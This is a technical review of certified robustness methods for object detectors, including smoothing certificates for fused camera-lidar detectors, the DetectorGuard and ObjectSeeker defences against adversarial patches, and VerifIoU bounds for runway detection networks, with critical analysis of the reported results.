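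The simulator cannot produce the infinitely many images inside an interval, so Mx and Mp cannot be measured directly. Huang and colleagues assume that, in a small enough interval, no two inputs differ more than the two at its ends, so they can measure the distance between those two instead. They say this assumption is hard to prove, and support it with measurements on random pairs of images from six locations, taken from intervals of 0.06° and 0.07 metres. The certificates use rotation intervals wider than 0.06°, and the measurements did not include point clouds.

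The assumption looks most doubtful for point clouds. A laser beam might hit a car's thin radio antenna only in the middle of an interval, and at both ends miss it and hit a wall 20 metres behind. The measured Mp would then be close to 0, because the two ends agree, but the true value would be about 20. Such cases may be rare, but a proof has to exclude them. More commonly, the car turns out of a beam's path, and the beam's point jumps to the background and stays there. A jump of 20 metres is 80 times σp and would rule out a certificate for that interval, so the guarantee also depends on how one matches the points of two clouds.

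### Separate certificates for detection and overlap

The detection certificate covers only the highest confidence score among all boxes labelled as a car. It succeeds if the lower bound on the median of this score is at least 0.8. Using the highest score avoids having to match boxes across noisy copies. But the certificate does not show where the box is, and a confident false detection elsewhere in the scene would satisfy it.

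The overlap certificate concerns the box itself, which has seven parameters: three coordinates for the centre, a width, a height, a length and a rotation angle r about the vertical axis. Smoothing gives a lower and an upper limit for each. Huang and colleagues then need the smallest IoU with the ground-truth box that these limits permit, with volumes in place of areas. Rotated boxes overlap in awkward shapes, so they compute a simpler lower bound:

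IoU ≥ h1 · (A1 − E1) / (V + V2 − h2 · (A2 − E2))

The numerator is a lower limit on the shared volume, and the denominator is an upper limit on the combined volume. For a given centre and angle, a smaller box never shares more volume with the true one, so the numerator uses the smallest permitted box and the denominator uses the largest. A1 and A2 are the areas these two boxes cover on the ground, and h1 and h2 are their smallest possible vertical overlaps with the true box. V is the volume of the true box, and V2 is the volume of the largest permitted box.

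E1 and E2 account for position and rotation. For each box size, Huang and colleagues work out where the corners could be on the ground and enclose all these positions in one convex shape. E is the area of this shape that lies outside the true car's footprint. No permitted box can have more than E of its footprint outside the true one, so at least A − E must overlap it.

This bound is safe but loose. For a car 2 metres wide and 4 metres long, suppose the detector gets the size, height and angle exactly right but may misplace the centre by up to 20 centimetres in each direction on the ground. The enclosing shape measures 2.4 by 4.4 metres, so E is 2.56 square metres and the guaranteed overlap is 8 − 2.56 = 5.44 square metres, which gives an IoU of at least 0.515. The true worst case is an overlap of 1.8 × 3.8 = 6.84 square metres, with an IoU of 0.747. A certificate at an IoU of 0.5 fails once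 the uncertainty exceeds 21 centimetres, although the real IoU stays above 0.5 up to 48 centimetres.

### Certified rates in simulated traffic

All the data come from CARLA, a driving simulator. Huang and colleagues trained the detectors on 3,500 frames from one simulated town and certified them on 62 scenes per transformation in the same town. The scenes differ in the colour of the car ahead and in whether buildings and pedestrians are present, but they cover only 15 locations. Without a transformation, every detector found the car in every scene.

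MonoCon uses only the camera, and SECOND uses only the lidar. CLOCs combines SECOND's boxes with those of Faster R-CNN, which runs on the camera image. FocalsConv and MVX-Net also fuse both sensors. Huang and colleagues added MVX-Net in the version published in 2025. Each cell gives the percentage of scenes with a detection certificate at a score of 0.8, followed by the percentage with an overlap certificate at an IoU of 0.5.

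| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 10° | Turn up to 20° | Turn up to 30° | 10 to 11 m | 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 64.5 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 69.4 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 67.7 / 79.0 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 54.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
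| MVX-Net | both | unclear / 0 | unclear / 0 | unclear / 0 | 100 / 0 | 85.5 / 0 |

For rotations of up to 30°, the paper reports that FocalsConv has certified detection in all scenes but certified overlap in none. CLOCs has certified detection in 50% of scenes and certified overlap in 53.23%. A useful guarantee requires both for the same scene, and the two rates for CLOCs imply that between 3% and 50% of scenes have both.

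Two sets of figures are unreliable. *COMMIT* gives certified detection rates of 99.7% to 100% for MVX-Net under rotation, but its supplement gives 50.0% to 51.6%. The main paper's rate for 30° also exceeds the 93.55% that the smoothed detector achieved when Huang and colleagues searched for its worst angle, which a valid lower bound cannot do. For SECOND, the table shows overlap certificates in all scenes up to 20°, but a separate comparison on 15 of the same scenes reports none.

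The evidence supports some ways of fusing sensors for some movements, but not Huang and colleagues' general conclusion that fused detectors are more robust than those with one sensor. The comparison also depends on the score threshold. SECOND gets no detection certificates at 0.8, but at 0.5 it gets them in all scenes for turns of up to 25°, while CLOCs falls to 67.7% from 20° onwards. Since CLOCs contains SECOND, adding the camera made certified detection worse in this case. Under displacement, however, CLOCs has certificates in all scenes at 0.5 and SECOND has none. FocalsConv also loses all its detection certificates when the displacement range extends to 13 metres or more, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it relies too heavily on the image.

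To see how tight the certificates are, Huang and colleagues tested the smoothed detectors at steps of 0.01° and 1 millimetre. For rotations of up to 30°, CLOCs had a detection rate of 50% in these tests, the same as its certified rate. The overlap certificates are much looser. CLOCs kept an IoU above 0.5 in 98.4% of scenes, against 53.2% certified, and the convex shape around the corners probably explains part of this gap. Under rotation, all certified overlap rates fall to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6, while the KITTI benchmark requires at least 0.7 to count a car as detected.

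Smoothing had mixed effects. For turns of up to 20°, the original CLOCs kept its score above 0.8 in every scene, but the smoothed version did so in only half of them. For turns of up to 30°, smoothing raised the share of scenes where the score stayed above 0.8 from 3.2% to 50%. Doubling the noise raised the certified detection rate for this range to 79.0%.

### From the simulator to the road

The certificate assumes that the simulator is exact, so that each angle produces one image and one point cloud, and nothing else in the scene changes. Real sensors do not behave this way. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) describes how lidar returns sparse or wrong points for distant and dark objects. Two scans of the same motionless car can therefore differ. The noise added for smoothing may absorb small differences, but they would use up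 part of the limit on d, and the published certificates do not account for them.

Real cars turn and move at the same time. COMMIT's theorem allows several parameters to vary together, but a grid over both rotation and displacement would have 300,000 cells and need 300 million detector runs per scene, compared with 600,000 for rotation alone. The published experiments vary one parameter at a time.

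To support its use of a simulator, the supplement cites earlier work in which models performed similarly in CARLA and in the real world. It also lists the lack of tests on a real vehicle as a limitation. The detectors' scores suggest that the simulated task is much easier. All five reach 100% AP in simulation, but on KITTI, MonoCon scores 19.03% for cars at the moderate difficulty level and the other four score between 78% and 86%.

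Even with a perfect simulator, the certificate would cover only the scenes that someone had simulated. A vehicle on an unfamiliar street cannot produce the 600 rotated versions of what it sees, so Huang and colleagues intend certification to be done before deployment. The smoothed detector must still run on the road, and it processes around 100 noisy copies of the input for each prediction. A lidar that scans ten times a second would therefore require about 1,000 detector runs per second.

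An attacker might also interfere with only one sensor. Cheng, Choi and colleagues, in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked fused 3D detectors through the camera alone. COMMIT's certificates do not cover such attacks because its rotations and displacements always change both sensors' data consistently. *MMCert* (2024) comes closer to covering them. It treats each sensor's data as a set of basic elements, such as pixels or 3D points, and assumes an attacker can change only a limited number of them.

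### Work since COMMIT

No later work seems to have certified a 3D detector against a wider range of movements or on real driving data. Recent studies of lidar detectors measure robustness by experiment, as *Hi-ALPS* (2025) did for six detection systems. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues found in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) that even such experiments were rare and limited to older models. In their tests, detectors without anchor boxes were particularly easy to attack.

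For cameras alone, *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes progress on the step that COMMIT assumes. It computes proven limits on every pixel for a continuous range of camera positions and passes them on to networks including a YOLO detector. These limits hold between the sampled positions without any assumption about the ends of an interval. However, they apply to images rendered from a learned model of the scene. A fused detector would also need a similar method for lidar, including the beams that jump from the car to the background.

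## Masking defences against adversarial patches

In a patch hiding attack, someone places a printed pattern in a scene, perhaps on a T-shirt or a sign, so that the detector misses an object. The pattern covers few pixels but can change them completely, so it lies far outside the Euclidean limit of median smoothing. Two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, have proofs against such attacks. Both work with full-size detectors and lower AP by at most 1.4 percentage points. The stronger defence, ObjectSeeker, certifies 35% to 82% of the objects in standard datasets against a small patch far from the object, but only 10% to 23% if the patch may cover part of the object. Even for a certified object, a box that barely touches it can satisfy the certificate.

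### How a patch hides an object

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, used 13 patch attacks against 11 detectors. Without a defence, the attacked detectors' AP for people averaged 30.7%, ranging from 4.6% for DDETR to 65.1% for YOLOv7. The attacks also worked with printed patches photographed with a phone, but they weakened with distance, with AP rising from 60% close to the camera to 85% at 9 metres.

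The patch doesn't have to touch the object, because detectors also use the object's surroundings as evidence. The papers on both defences therefore report results for three patch positions. In the ObjectSeeker tests, an "over" patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box, a "far" patch is more than a tenth of the image's height and width away, and a "close" patch is anything in between.

### DetectorGuard: an alarm for missed objects

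*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside an image classifier of a kind already proven robust to patches. The classifier makes a coarse map of where objects are. If the map shows an object that the detector has not boxed, the system raises an alarm and outputs no boxes.

The classifier resists patches because each feature depends on only a small part of the image. It turns a 416 by 416 pixel image into a 48 by 48 grid of features. Each feature depends on a 33 by 33 pixel square, and the squares for neighbouring features are offset by 8 pixels. A 32 by 32 pixel patch can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304.

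Each feature contributes a score for every class, and the system replaces negative scores with 0. It adds up the scores over sliding windows of 8 by 8 features and marks a cell as occupied if its total exceeds a threshold. The patch can remove the evidence from the 64 features it affects, but because no score is negative, it can't cancel evidence from the others. Raising the score for "background" doesn't help the attacker either, because the map uses only the highest score among the object classes.

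It then compares the map with the detector's boxes and erases the occupied cells inside each box. If a dense cluster of occupied cells remains, the detector has probably missed something, and the system raises an alarm. A few scattered cells do not trigger it. If the detector finds an object that the map lacks, the system accepts the detection. This rule keeps AP high even though the classifier misses many objects, but the objects it misses get no protection.

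To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal first check that the system detects it on the clean image. Then, for every allowed patch position, they set the scores of all affected features to 0 and recompute the map. If a dense cluster remains inside the object's box every time, they certify the object. They prove that, for any patch in these positions, the system will then either output a box that covers part of the object or raise an alarm.

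The guarantee allows some poor outputs. For example, a patch could make the detector report one bird as large as the whole image. The bird's box erases every occupied cell, so no alarm goes off. The box also covers part of every pedestrian, so the theorem counts them all as detected. Xiang and Mittal argue that partial detection is often enough, since a self-driving car that detects part of a pedestrian can still stop. That argument works for a box near the pedestrian, but a box around the whole image gives the car little useful information.

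The certificates also cover few objects. With YOLOv4 as the detector and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels (0.6% of the image), Xiang and Mittal certified 24.6% of objects on Pascal VOC against far patches, 18.6% against close ones and 7.5% against patches over the object. Simulating a perfect detector from the annotations raised the first figure only to 28.6%, so the robust classifier is the main limitation. The classifier takes about as long as the detector, so running both takes about twice as long as the detector alone on one processor, but hardly any longer on two. With YOLOv4, the system raised a false alarm on 4.0% of clean VOC images.

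### ObjectSeeker: covering half of the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the robust classifier and the alarm. It covers part of the image with a mask, runs an ordinary detector on what remains, and repeats this with many masks. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on that run.

The system draws k vertical and k horizontal lines, evenly spaced across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, one with each side of the line masked, which gives 4k masked copies. For example, in an image of 80 by 80 pixels with k = 3, the lines are at 20, 40 and 60 in each direction, and there are 12 copies. A pedestrian occupies the area from x = 28 to 52 and y = 24 to 76, where y is measured down from the top. An attacker places a patch of 16 by 16 pixels above the pedestrian, from x = 32 to 48 and y = 2 to 18.

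The vertical line at 40 cuts through the patch, so both copies made from that line still contain part of the patch. Each of the other five lines has the whole patch on one side, and masking that side removes it. Five of the 12 copies are therefore clean. One of them masks everything above y = 20 and shows the whole pedestrian.

This works wherever the patch is, and the system does not need the patch's size, shape or position as input. The lines are 20 pixels apart, so a 16-pixel patch can cross at most one vertical and one horizontal line, and at least four copies are clean. To leave no clean copy, a patch would have to cross all six lines, so it would have to be more than 40 pixels wide and high. With the standard setting of k = 30, a patch would have to span about 94% of the image in both directions to cross every line.

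But a clean copy helps only if it shows enough of the object. Suppose the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, from y = 42 to 58. Two clean copies still show part of the pedestrian. One shows the 16 rows above y = 40 and the other shows the 16 rows below y = 60, so the detector would have to recognise a person from the head or the legs alone. Extra lines help a little because the masks can then follow the edges of the patch more closely.

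### Merging the boxes and proving the result

The system has no way to identify which copies are clean, so it collects the boxes from all of them. Many of these boxes are duplicates or show only part of an object. The system also runs the detector on the unmasked image and discards any box from a masked copy if a box of the same class from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. It groups the remaining boxes by overlap, merges each group into one larger box, and outputs these together with the boxes from the unmasked image.

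The attacker controls the unmasked image and all copies that still show the patch, and could use them to interfere with the merging. The proof therefore has to show that a good box from a clean copy survives whatever the other boxes are. Let G be the ground-truth box, M a box from a clean copy, and τ = 0.6 the threshold for discarding. Xiang and colleagues measure how much of the true box an output box D covers:

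IoA(G, D) = area(G ∩ D) / area(G)

They call this intersection over area (IoA) and set it to 0 if the classes differ. Suppose the system discards M because D, a box from the unmasked image, covers more than 60% of it. At most area(M \ G), the part of M outside the true box, can lie in the wrong place. The rest of the shared area must be inside G, so

IoA(G, D) > (τ · area(M) − area(M \ G)) / area(G).

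If the system keeps M, M covers at least this much of the object. Merging M with other boxes cannot reduce that coverage. The limit therefore holds for the final output in every case.

In the example, suppose the detector draws a box exactly around the visible 16 rows of the pedestrian. This box has an area of 24 × 16 = 384 pixels and lies entirely inside the true box, which has an area of 24 × 52 = 1,248 pixels. The limit is 0.6 × 384 / 1,248 ≈ 0.18, so some output box labelled "person" must cover more than 18% of the true box.

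The certification procedure repeats this for every allowed patch position. Each time, it looks for a clean copy with a box whose limit exceeds a chosen threshold T, and it certifies the object only if it always finds one. This is a worst-case guarantee with no sampling error, and it holds even against attackers who know exactly how the defence works. However, the procedure needs a clean image, the true box, and a stated patch size and shape, so it can certify objects in a test set but not new objects that a camera records on the road.

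### How many objects get a certificate

Xiang and colleagues tested two base detectors, the one-stage YOLOR and a two-stage Mask R-CNN built on the Swin Transformer. The patch was a square covering 1% of the image. They set T to 0 and adjusted the confidence thresholds so that the system found 80% of the objects in clean images on VOC and KITTI, and 60% on COCO. The table gives the percentage of annotated objects that received a certificate, with DetectorGuard's result in brackets.

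| Dataset | Base detector | AP, ordinary | AP, ObjectSeeker | Far patch | Close patch | Patch over object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 (32.7) | 46.7 (25.1) | 18.0 (12.0) |
| VOC | Swin | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 (31.2) | 55.2 (23.0) | 22.5 (10.4) |
| COCO | YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 (13.7) | 28.8 (8.0) | 15.5 (3.0) |
| COCO | Swin | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 (11.4) | 24.8 (6.8) | 11.7 (2.4) |
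| KITTI | YOLOR | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3 (24.2) | 48.9 (8.3) | 10.3 (0.7) |
| KITTI | Swin | 89.5 | 89.4 | 68.8 (23.9) | 43.7 (8.3) | 10.5 (0.7) |

ObjectSeeker does better than DetectorGuard in every column, even though its certificates also cover the class label and DetectorGuard's do not. The last column also gives certified recall against an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, because Xiang and colleagues found that this equals the figure for patches over the object. Printed T-shirts put the patch over the object. The low recall in this column is partly unavoidable, because 47.2% of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, and no detector can find the many that it can hide completely. On VOC, the share is only 9.7%, so small objects explain much less of the low recall there.

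The size and shape of the patch matter less than its position. As the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall hardly changed for far and close patches and fell gradually for patches over the object. For YOLOR on VOC, certified recall for patches over the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% when a 1% patch was stretched into rectangles with side ratios of up to 16 to 1.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With k = 30, the detector runs 121 times per image, 120 of them on masked copies. Xiang and colleagues also tried k = 10, which needs 41 runs. At an image size of 1280 pixels, those 41 runs took 771 milliseconds on one GPU and 117 on eight. Reducing the size to 640 pixels cut the time on eight GPUs to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, and lowered certified recall against far patches only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, recall dropped to 41.2%.

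### What counts as finding the object

All the figures in the table use T = 0, so one shared pixel and the right label are enough. The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 is much stricter. An IoU of 0.5 implies an IoA of at least 0.5, but the IoU can be low even when the IoA is high. In the 80-by-80 example, a "person" box around the whole image has an IoA of 1 and an IoU of 1,248 / 6,400 ≈ 0.20. In a crowd, one person's box may also overlap a hidden neighbour and satisfy the neighbour's certificate.

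The KITTI results show how much easier the IoA condition is to meet. With YOLOR, 82.3% of objects have a certificate against far patches, although the system correctly detects only 80% of objects on clean images. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a defence could satisfy its certificate by covering the whole image with one huge box per class whenever it detects an attack.

Stricter thresholds reduce certified recall considerably. Averaged over different values of T, certified recall for YOLOR on VOC is 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for patches over the object. Another version of ObjectSeeker certifies an IoU of 0.5 by treating boxes well away from the mask separately. Against far patches, it certifies 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO with YOLOR, and 34.9% on VOC and 28.6% on COCO with Swin. These are strong results for full-size detectors, since they cover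 both position and class at the usual threshold. However, Xiang and colleagues give no IoU certificates for close patches or patches over the object, and describe the problem as significantly harder.

Neither defence limits invented objects, one of the three ways a detector can fail. ObjectSeeker may make them easier to produce, because if a patch makes the detector report a car in just one of the 120 masked copies, that car can end up in the output. With DetectorGuard, a patch can raise the classifier's scores without limit, so an attacker could probably trigger the alarm on purpose. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with a second robust classifier, but they describe this as an empirical defence, without a proof.

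### Several patches

Both theorems, as published, assume a single patch. They also cover several small patches that all fit inside one region of the certified size, but not patches that are farther apart, such as those printed on the shirts of two people on opposite sides of a street.

ObjectSeeker can handle two patches by applying two masks at once. Xiang and colleagues tested this against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, using all pairs from a set of 40 masks (up to 820 combinations). With YOLOR on 200 VOC images, the reported certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches over the object. These figures are estimates, because the test included only one in 2,500 of the more than 100 billion pairs of patch positions in a 600 by 1000 pixel image, and an untested pair might defeat the defence. Xiang and Mittal's test of DetectorGuard with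 two patches has the same limitation, since it included only a sixteenth of the position combinations, on 50 images.

### Certified and uncertified defences under attack

No published attack seems to have broken either theorem, but several defences without proofs work better against known attacks. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences under the T-SEA attack with one patch per image. YOLOv3's AP for people was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker. It was 87.4% with either NutNet or NAPGuard, which have no proofs. ObjectSeeker's merged boxes may partly explain the gap, because they can cover an object and still have an IoU below 0.5.

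These comparisons favour uncertified defences if the attacker doesn't know about them. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against specific defences, the attacks easily bypassed SAC, while PAD mostly withstood them. But PAD takes about 30 seconds per image and has no proof that it would withstand better attacks. ObjectSeeker has a proof of robustness, but on current figures it covers at most about a quarter of objects when the attacker can place the patch anywhere.

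Tests of ObjectSeeker against multiple patches have given conflicting results. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that its performance dropped significantly on images of people, most of which contained more than one patch. When Zheng and colleagues tested it, a second patch lowered its AP by only a quarter of a point. They may have used the larger mask set for two patches, since they mention its growing computational load and give no result for three.

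### Certified patch defences since ObjectSeeker

No later work seems to have improved on these certificates for detectors that output boxes. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) reports better "provable" accuracy for Ad_YOLO+, a YOLOv5x with an extra layer trained to find patches. This result should not count as a certificate without a separate proof, because training on examples of patches does not guarantee anything about other patches.

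Some of the continuing research on classifiers addresses ObjectSeeker's weaknesses. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computation needed for masking by running the first part of the network only once and masking its intermediate features instead of the image. That part must use small image regions, as in DetectorGuard, so that the patch affects only some of the features. A detector built this way might avoid most of the 121 full runs, though it would need new training and might lose accuracy. *CertMask* (2025) constructs a set of masks that provably covers every patch position, with computation that grows only linearly, but it leaves patches of unknown size to future work. ObjectSeeker already handles unknown sizes, but it has to mask much more of the image.

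*PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies classifiers that list all the kinds of object in an image, a task that is closer to detection but does not locate the objects. Certificates usually start from a clean image, but *MRCert* (October 2026) provides them for images that may already contain a patch. A similar method for detectors would let a system in use check its own output. ObjectSeeker's procedure can't be used this way because it needs the true box.

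## Runway detectors: bounding the overlap score on small networks

Smoothing and masking certify procedures that call the network dozens or thousands of times per image. Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, instead proved bounds on the output of the unmodified network. They published the method in 2024 and presented it in 2025 as VerifIoU. It gives a worst-case guarantee with no sampling error for a network that runs once per image. But the networks they tested have only a few convolutional layers and output a single box, and most runway certificates no longer hold once the noise reaches a fifth of a grey level.

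### Finding the runway from the air

An aircraft that lands by camera has to work out its position and orientation relative to the runway from the image. Daedalean, a Swiss company, proposed a system with two networks for this. The first finds the runway and draws a box around it. The second receives the part of the image around that box and locates the runway's four corners. Given the runway's real dimensions, the corners determine where the camera is. If the first network mistakenly draws the box around a motorway next to the airport, the second cannot locate the runway's corners.

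Cohen and colleagues took their runway images from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset of synthetic and real aerial images from the approach and landing phases. Many of the synthetic images come from Google Earth. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that the real images appear only in the test set and that each image has one annotated runway. Because there is only one runway to find, a network can output a single box without NMS, which makes the task a convenient place to start.

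### One property, proved in two steps

Let s0 be the original image, Ω(s0) the perturbation set, f(s) the box that the network outputs for image s, and G the ground-truth box. The network is stable at s0 if

min over s in Ω(s0) of IoU(G, f(s)) ≥ t.

Cohen and colleagues use t = 0.5. The property concerns only the box's position, not its label. With one runway and one box, missing the runway and detecting one elsewhere are the same failure, which the property rules out. However, a network that always outputs a box will also output one for an image without a runway.

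The proof first computes lower and upper limits for the box's four corner coordinates over the whole perturbation set. Any sound bound-propagation method can do this. Cohen and colleagues tried plain intervals, CROWN, and CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that reduces computation by using intervals for the inner layers and CROWN's backward substitution only for the output. The proof then finds the lowest IoU that any box within these limits can have. If it is at least 0.5, the image gets a certificate; otherwise, the result is unknown.

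### Exact limits on the overlap

An obvious way to bound the IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in its formula. Cohen and colleagues call this the vanilla version. Suppose the ground truth and the original prediction are both (10, 10, 30, 30), and each coordinate may move by 2 pixels either way. The width and height of the predicted box then lie between 16 and 24, so its area lies between 256 and 576. The intersection is between 16 and 20 pixels wide and equally high, with an area between 256 and 400. The union can therefore be at most 576 + 400 − 256 = 720. Dividing the smallest intersection by the largest union gives

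IoU ≥ 256 / 720 ≈ 0.36,

and the certificate fails. The upper limit is 400 / 256 ≈ 1.56, which is impossible for an IoU.

The calculation goes wrong because it combines the area of one box with the intersection of another. An area of 576 requires the largest box, from (8, 8) to (32, 32), which contains the whole ground truth and so has an intersection of 400. An intersection of 256 requires the smallest box, from (12, 12) to (28, 28).

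Cohen and colleagues avoid this by treating the IoU as one function of the predicted box's four coordinates. If only the right edge moves, the IoU rises or stays at zero as that edge moves right towards the true right edge. Past that point, the union keeps growing but the intersection does not, so the IoU falls. The other edges behave the same way. For each coordinate, the IoU is therefore highest at the ground-truth value, and its lowest value over any range is at one end of the range.

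Rossetti (2026), in the blog post *VerifIoU*, sets out what follows. The highest IoU comes from moving every coordinate as close to its true value as its range allows:

zi* = min(max(gi, lower limit of zi), upper limit of zi).

The lowest IoU occurs at one of the 16 combinations of range ends, which Chiang and colleagues also checked for their smoothed boxes. If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right edge, the lower limit is 0. In the example, the worst of the 16 is the smallest box, with an IoU of 256 / 400 = 0.64, so the image gets its certificate. For this 20-by-20 box, the exact calculation certifies movements of up to 2.9 pixels per coordinate, and interval arithmetic only 1.3.

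The minimum IoU is exact for the four coordinate ranges, but it may be lower than any IoU the network can produce. Suppose a perturbation can only shift the whole box diagonally, by up to 3.5 pixels in each direction. The IoU then never falls below 0.52. But the range for each coordinate is 3.5 pixels either way, and together those ranges also allow a box that has shrunk on all sides, with an IoU of 0.42. The certificate fails because it has to account for that box, even though the network can't produce it.

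### Results on digits and runways

Cohen and colleagues ran tests on 40 images from each of two datasets, one of handwritten digits on a 90 by 90 pixel canvas and the other of 256 by 256 pixel LARD images. They use "white noise" to mean the ℓ∞ ball, so the certificates cover any pattern within it that an attacker might choose, not only random noise. The table gives the percentage of runway boxes certified with CROWN. The conversions to grey levels assume pixel values from 0 to 1, and the contrast conversions are for a pixel at level 200.

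| Change | Limit | In grey levels | Interval arithmetic for IoU | Exact IoU limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9 | 86.1 |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 2 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 4 | 32.0 | 58.8 |
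| Contrast | 0.03 | 6 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

The sample is small. The noise and brightness percentages are all multiples of 1/36, so 97.2% probably means 35 of 36 boxes. The contrast figures must come from a larger set, because 13.4% is not a possible share of 40 or fewer images. A set of 97 images would fit all six.

The certified share depends on both steps of the proof. At a noise limit of 0.0004, the exact IoU limits raise it from 25.0% to 97.2%, and they take very little time compared with bounding the coordinates. If the hybrid method replaces CROWN, the share drops to 8.3%. Plain intervals in the first step certified no boxes for either runways or digits. At the same noise limit, CROWN with exact IoU limits certified 66.6% of the digits, a lower share than for the runways even though the digit images are smaller.

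The network tolerates much larger changes in brightness than in noise because a brightness change has only one parameter. CROWN can use this fact because it traces its bounds back to the input. Interval arithmetic soon loses this information and treats a brightness change of 0.004 like independent noise of the same size. This probably explains why the hybrid method certified no runway boxes for the brightness and contrast changes in the table.

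All these changes are tiny. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, no perturbation in the largest noise set has a Euclidean length above 0.355, so the whole set fits inside the ball of radius 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues used. If images are stored at this size in whole grey levels, even the largest noise set contains only the original image. Shrinking a larger photograph can produce differences of a fraction of a level, so the set still has some practical meaning. A brightness limit of 0.008 allows a change of at most two whole levels up or down, which makes five images. An engineer could run the network on all five, so the proof adds only the values in between. For now, the proof is useful as a demonstration of the method, which would be needed for sets too large to test.

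Cohen and colleagues also followed an aircraft along one approach, with brightness changes of up to 0.002, or half a grey level. The certified IoU was high for most of the approach but dropped to 0.34 for an image taken far from the runway. A distant runway has a small box, and a small box loses more overlap when its edges move. They suggest retraining the network or adding a safety net that monitors its output. They do not settle the distance from which detection should be stable, or the IoU it should reach. Without those requirements, it is hard to tell whether a failed certificate at long range matters.

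### From one box to a landing system

Proving that the runway box is stable would cover only half of the system that Daedalean proposed. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) had already verified, against the same three kinds of change, networks that find key points for estimating an aircraft's position. Cohen and colleagues compared the two sets of results and took the smaller tolerance in each case.

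| Change | Share of images certified | Runway box | Key points | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The key-point network limits the system's noise tolerance to 0.00000001, about 1/400,000 of a grey level. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart in the brighter half of the pixel scale, so rounding would erase noise this small in every bright pixel. In practice, the combined certificate covers only the original image.

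The network that limits the system depends on how many images must pass. If 80% are enough, the limit is the runway-box network, which tolerates a brightness change of 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the key-point network. If all images must pass, the key-point network is the limit, and its extremely low tolerance seems to be due to a few difficult images.

Cohen and colleagues call the combination naive, and taking the smaller tolerance does not prove anything about the whole system. If each network passes on 90% of images, they may fail on different ones, so only 80% are sure to pass both. A perturbation that moves the runway box also changes which part of the image the key-point network receives, and a proof about small pixel changes in a fixed crop does not cover a shifted crop.

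An IoU of 0.5 is also too low for this purpose. If the true box is (10, 10, 30, 30), a prediction of (10, 10, 30, 20) passes, although it omits the lower half of the runway, including the two corners nearest to the aircraft. Either the crop would need a wide margin or the threshold would have to be higher. A proof for the whole system would have to cover the key-point network's output on every crop that the range of possible boxes can produce.

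Rossetti points out another restriction. VerifIoU compares all the perturbed images with the same ground-truth box. That is correct for noise, brightness and contrast, which leave the runway where it was, but not for a movement of the camera. Suppose the view shifts so that a 20-by-20 runway box moves 8 pixels to the side. A detector that follows the runway perfectly then has an IoU of only 0.43 with the old box and fails the test. Rossetti proposes moving the ground truth together with the image and proving a limit on

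min over κ of IoU(G(κ), f(s(κ))),

where κ stands for the camera movement. Rotation makes this harder, because an upright rectangle no longer fits a tilted runway well. Rossetti suggests describing the runway by a polygon, perhaps with 256 corners, and bounding its overlap with the predicted box.

### Training a network to be provable

Cohen and colleagues proposed certified training as future work for the images on which their network was unstable. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) defines it as "training with a loss that promotes strong certificates". Like ordinary training, it adjusts the network's weights to match its outputs to the annotations. It also computes limits on the output over a set of perturbed versions of each training image, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within those limits.

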